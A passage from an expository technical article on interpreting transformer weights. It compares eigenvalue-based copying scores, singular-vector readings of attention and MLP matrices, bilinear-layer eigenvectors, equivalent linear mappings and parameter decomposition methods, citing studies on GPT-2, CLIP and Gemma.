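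By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when inspecting the weights. In a two-layer model, the score picked out the *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used the score to confirm the opposite behaviour in a small model, where the second-layer heads write the negative of what they read. The eigenvalues are trustworthy there because the heads' OV circuits looked much like a negative identity matrix, which is a normal matrix.

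### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Now consider a vocabulary of two tokens and a head with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 10 and token 2's by only 0.5. The only eigenvector is token 1 alone, so the eigenvectors don't reflect the head's largest effect.

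Elhage and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that eigenvectors need not be orthogonal and that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower the logit of the token it reads. They treat the score as strong evidence of "copying on average", but not as proof. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) concludes from real, positive eigenvalues that an OV matrix must be symmetric and positive definite, but the matrix above is neither.

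The numerator of the score is sound, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace, which is the sum of every token's effect on itself. The trouble comes from the denominator, which leaves out everything above the diagonal in the Schur form. A stricter score divides the trace by the sum of the singular values instead. Writing $M = \sum_i s_iu_iv_i^\top$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,M}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,(u_i^\top v_i)}{\sum_i s_i},$$

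the average cosine between what the head reads and what it writes, weighted by gain. This equals 1 only if every $u_i$ with a nonzero gain is the same as its $v_i$, which makes $M$ symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

Elhage and colleagues also suggest counting the tokens that raise their own logit and counting those that raise it more than any other logit. The table compares all four measures.

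| Rows of $M$ | Copying score | Tokens that raise themselves | Tokens that raise themselves most | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2), (0.2, 0.7) | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 10), (0, 0.5) | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.10 |
| (3, 4), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.37 |

The stricter score treats all tokens as equally important, so a head that copies common words well could still score badly if it does something strange with rare ones. The score would also penalise a head that copies a word's gender or tense but not the word itself.

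The most convincing evidence combines an attention head's weights with its behaviour on real text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it already appears in the text. They supported this account, called *copy suppression*, with evidence from the weights, and it explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

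### Maps into a different space

Eigenvectors require the input and output to be in the same space, and most weight matrices in a transformer don't meet this condition. The first matrix of an MLP in Gemma-2-2B, for example, maps a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions to 9,216 hidden units, so it has no eigenvectors. Even if the matrix were square, its eigenvectors would be meaningless, because reordering the hidden units would change them without changing what the network does.

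Eigenvalue analysis is better suited to the product $W_OW_V$, since it maps the residual stream at one position to the residual stream at another. Elhage and colleagues note that some heads have large negative eigenvalues for this product and mostly attend to the current token, which suggests that they delete information.

The matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines where a head attends, assigns a pair of vectors a number, the attention score $x^\top W_{QK}\,y$, instead of mapping one vector to another. If we change coordinates so that $x = Tx'$ and $y = Ty'$, $W_{QK}$ becomes $T^\top W_{QK}T$, whereas the matrix $A$ of a map from the space to itself becomes $T^{-1}AT$. Any change of coordinates therefore preserves the eigenvalues of $A$, but in general only rotations and reflections preserve those of $W_{QK}$.

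Every matrix has singular vectors, which pair input directions with output directions, but finding them requires choosing how to measure length in both the input and output spaces. Normalisation gives some reason to use the ordinary dot product in the residual stream, because many models divide each vector by its ordinary length before passing it to a layer.

### Singular vectors as lists of words

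In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black found that many singular vectors of GPT-2's weights are easy to interpret. They multiplied the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, the lists for different vectors contained words about fire, rain, dogs and other subjects. Random matrices did not produce lists with a common subject.

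They labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, 40 in each of 24 layers. By a subjective criterion, most directions in the later layers were interpretable, but few in the earliest layers were. The first singular vector usually just separated common tokens from rare ones. Removing the "fire" direction from its attention head lowered the model's logit for "fire" more than removing other directions did, but removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

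Two mathematical facts limit what one can read into such lists. First, when singular vectors have nearly equal gains, only the plane they span is reliable, not the individual vectors, as with PCs of similar variance. Second, the singular vectors of a matrix are orthogonal even if the concepts they are taken to represent are not. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) avoids the first problem by using the angles between whole subspaces to compare two heads. This measure recovers the known interactions in the indirect-object task more clearly than an older score based on the size of the product of the heads' matrices.

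Researchers nevertheless continued to treat individual singular vectors as features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, point out that several studies had assumed this without sound justification, and ask when and why it should hold. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes decomposing MLP weights instead of training sparse autoencoders, which would save much computation.

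### Tests on GPT-2 and CLIP

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested whether a few singular directions are enough to run a known behaviour. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave every singular direction a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,p \,\|\, p_m\,\bigr] + \lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

where $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the original and masked models, KL measures how far apart they are, and the second term favours small masks. In the OV and MLP matrices, lowering a mask replaces a direction's activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. This disturbs the model less than setting it to zero would.

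| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95% | – | – | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 97% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of pruning on the last two tasks as minimal. The pronoun results support this description, but it is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33 on greater-than (choosing a number larger than an earlier one). Exact match may be too strict for greater-than, since many numbers are correct answers.

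Keeping the directions with the largest singular values reproduced the model much less well than keeping those selected by the learned masks. In one important head, the first direction responded mainly to the first token of the text, while the 28th responded to people's names. This makes sense because a large singular value matters little if the network seldom produces the input for that direction.

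Some of the evidence is causal. Scaling the model's activity along directions that distinguish "he" from "she" flipped its choice of pronoun every time. But the experiments don't show that singular vectors are better than other bases, because the baselines also used singular directions, just different ones. A stronger control would learn masks in a randomly rotated basis of the same matrices. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming these directions correspond to subroutines.

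CLIP places images and text in a shared space, which makes it easier to check what a direction means. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) decomposes the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder and describes each singular vector as a sum of up to five phrases from a large pool. A vector for "a red apple" therefore need not be reduced to just "apple" or "red". The phrases for one vector were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for another were various descriptions of winter.

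Their algorithm picks each new phrase for how well it fits what remains unexplained and how closely it resembles the phrases already chosen. The second criterion makes the descriptions look coherent even when the vector isn't, so a coherent description is weak evidence that the vector is coherent. The edits are better evidence, because Gentile and colleagues report that strengthening or weakening particular singular vectors improved classification and reduced the model's reliance on spurious cues without retraining. They also found that fine-tuning mostly reweighted existing directions instead of creating new ones.

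### An apparent failure in Gemma

Singular vectors of whole weight matrices seemed to do badly in one recent comparison. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured the share of a layer's squared output length in Gemma-2-2B that lies along each singular vector, minus the share along a random direction. They compared the SVD of a whole matrix with *tiled* SVD, which cuts the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposes each block separately. In the attention output of layer 18, the average share was 0.102 for the whole matrix and 0.383 for the tiles.

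But the comparison is unfair. With default settings, each method supplies eight directions for this matrix. The eight from the whole matrix are orthogonal, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average can't exceed 0.125. Their average of 0.102 means they hold about 82% of the output together, which is very good. The tiled directions' shares add up to 306%, which is possible only because the directions overlap and count the same activity several times, as the eigenmodes did in the two-unit example. The MLP results have the same problem. The limit there is about 0.028 for 36 directions, so the whole-matrix averages of 0.012 to 0.016 mean the directions together hold roughly half of the output.

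This measure is also a kind of variance explained, which favours directions computed from the outputs themselves over any decomposition of the weights.

A second experiment by Manvi and Tajreen is more useful because it tests whether directions can be read through the unembedding. They added a direction to the residual stream and compared the resulting change in logits with the change predicted from the unembedding. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was between $-0.03$ and 0.07 in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. The high correlation in the last layer is unsurprising, since almost nothing lies between that layer and the output. But the low correlations in the early layers suggest that a list of tokens is a poor guide to what an early direction does, which may be why Millidge and Black found so few interpretable directions there.

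### Bilinear layers

In one type of layer, eigenvectors and singular vectors can't come apart. An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit. A *bilinear* layer multiplies pairs of linear readouts instead, so hidden unit $k$ computes $(w_k^\top x)(v_k^\top x)$. Any linear readout of the layer, with weight $c_k$ on unit $k$, is then

$$\sum_k c_k\,(w_k^\top x)(v_k^\top x) = x^\top B\,x, \qquad B = \sum_k c_k\,w_kv_k^\top.$$

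As with the growth rate of a recurrent network, only the symmetric part $(B+B^\top)/2$ affects the result, so we can use that in place of $B$. It has orthogonal eigenvectors $e_i$ and real eigenvalues, and the readout becomes

$$x^\top Bx = \sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i^\top x)^2.$$

The singular values are just $|\lambda_i|$. Each eigenvector contributes separately to the output, with a sign that depends only on its eigenvalue.

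In an ICLR 2025 paper, Michael Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to interpret small networks from their weights alone. In image classifiers, the leading eigenvectors for a digit looked like recognisable strokes, and a few were enough to classify most images. They also used the eigenvectors to detect overfitting and to design images that fool the classifier. In a small language model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that handles negated sentiment, as in "not good". This part of the analysis wasn't based on weights alone, because they had to take the output directions from sparse autoencoders.

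Orthogonality doesn't guarantee that each eigenvector is a sensible concept. Suppose that a readout detects two features occurring together by computing $x_1x_2$. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the features, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Neither eigenvector is one of the features, and it takes both to express a simple "and".

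The eigenvectors also depend on coordinates, because $B$ assigns a number to each vector, as $W_{QK}$ does to each pair of vectors. If we measure $x_2$ on a scale ten times finer, the same product $x_1x_2$ decomposes into $x_1 + 10x_2$ and $x_1 - 10x_2$ in the original units. So in bilinear layers the eigenvectors no longer conflict with the singular vectors, but they lose the eigenmodes' independence of scale. The eigenvectors also need not match the PCs of the layer's input, since $B$ doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

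### A linear map for each input

Most large language models aren't bilinear, but one can still write their output for a given text as a matrix times the input. Elhage and colleagues observed that an attention-only model becomes linear if one records its attention patterns and holds them fixed. James Golden extended the idea to complete models in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* by also fixing the input-dependent factors in the normalisation layers and MLPs.

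A common activation function maps an input $z$ to $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $z = 2$, $\sigma(z)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we hold $\sigma(z)$ at 0.881, the function becomes multiplication by 0.881, which gives exactly the right output at $z = 2$. But the true slope there is 1.091, so the fixed version underestimates the effect of a small change in $z$ by 19%.

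Unlike the layer Jacobians described earlier, the resulting matrices reproduce the present output and don't predict how it would respond to a perturbation. Their singular vectors show how the model assembles this prediction. Golden decodes these vectors into tokens, for the whole model or for single layers and modules, and uses the singular values to estimate how many dimensions a prediction involves. He demonstrates the method on several model families, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

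Matching the output exactly on one input places few constraints on the matrix, because adding any matrix that maps that input to zero leaves the result unchanged. The matrix also depends on what one holds fixed. For the product $x_1x_2$, fixing either factor attributes the whole output to the other. The two resulting descriptions are both exact but have different singular vectors. Holding the gates and attention patterns fixed is a reasonable convention, but it hides the computation that sets them.

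### Combining principal components with gradients

The *Local Interaction Basis*, which Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses both activations and gradients, because weights alone don't show which inputs occur and principal components don't show which activity matters later. It first finds the principal components of a layer's activations, drops those with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to equal variance. In these new coordinates, it averages $J^\top J$ over the data, where $J$ is the Jacobian from this layer to the next, and takes the eigenvectors of the average. The method is close to balanced truncation, but uses one layer's gradients in place of the observability Gramian.

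For a single step of the two-unit example, the method's first coordinate weights unit 2 about 2.2 times as heavily as unit 1, whereas the first PC weights it 0.03 times as heavily.

In small trained networks that did modular addition or classified images, the new basis found more of the directions relevant to the computation than PCA did, and these interacted more sparsely. In language models, it didn't substantially improve sparsity or interpretability, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form isn't suitable for them. One plausible reason is that the new basis, like every other basis considered so far, can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions. Averaging the gradients may also hide interactions that happen only on a few inputs.

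### Decomposing the parameters

More recent work splits up the weights themselves without requiring a basis. The SVD already writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the pieces must be orthogonal. Without that constraint, a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so another criterion is necessary to choose among them. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces such that only a few are necessary for each input.

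The two singular values of the two-dimensional identity matrix are equal, so its SVD can return any pair of perpendicular axes. If every input activates either unit 1 or unit 2 but never both, splitting the matrix along the units' own axes requires one piece per input, whereas splitting it along their sum and difference requires two. Choosing the first split requires data about the inputs, because both splits are valid SVDs of the weights.

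*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) traces the approach from a first method by Dan Braun and colleagues to *stochastic parameter decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues. The later method uses rank-one pieces that must add up to the original weights. For every input, a small auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is, and training then shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts. If the output stays the same however much they shrink, they weren't necessary for that input. A penalty on total importance keeps the number of necessary pieces low. Unlike singular vectors, the pieces can outnumber the dimensions of the matrix.

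*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended the method to sequences, tested it on a toy model of induction heads, and applied it to GPT-2 small, where it found some interpretable components. These components are far from a full account of even that model. In May, the interpretability company Goodfire (2026) presented a new method for studying parameters, but said there had still been little progress in understanding how parameters and nonlinearities compute.

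Part of the difficulty may be that some weights do nothing useful. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread splits the prediction of a one-layer transformer into paths and finds it unclear which weights improve predictions in some context and which just add noise that the model tolerates. The SVD of a weight matrix decomposes both kinds together. A method that tests pieces on data is more likely to separate them, but it can only show how a piece affects predictions on the inputs tested.
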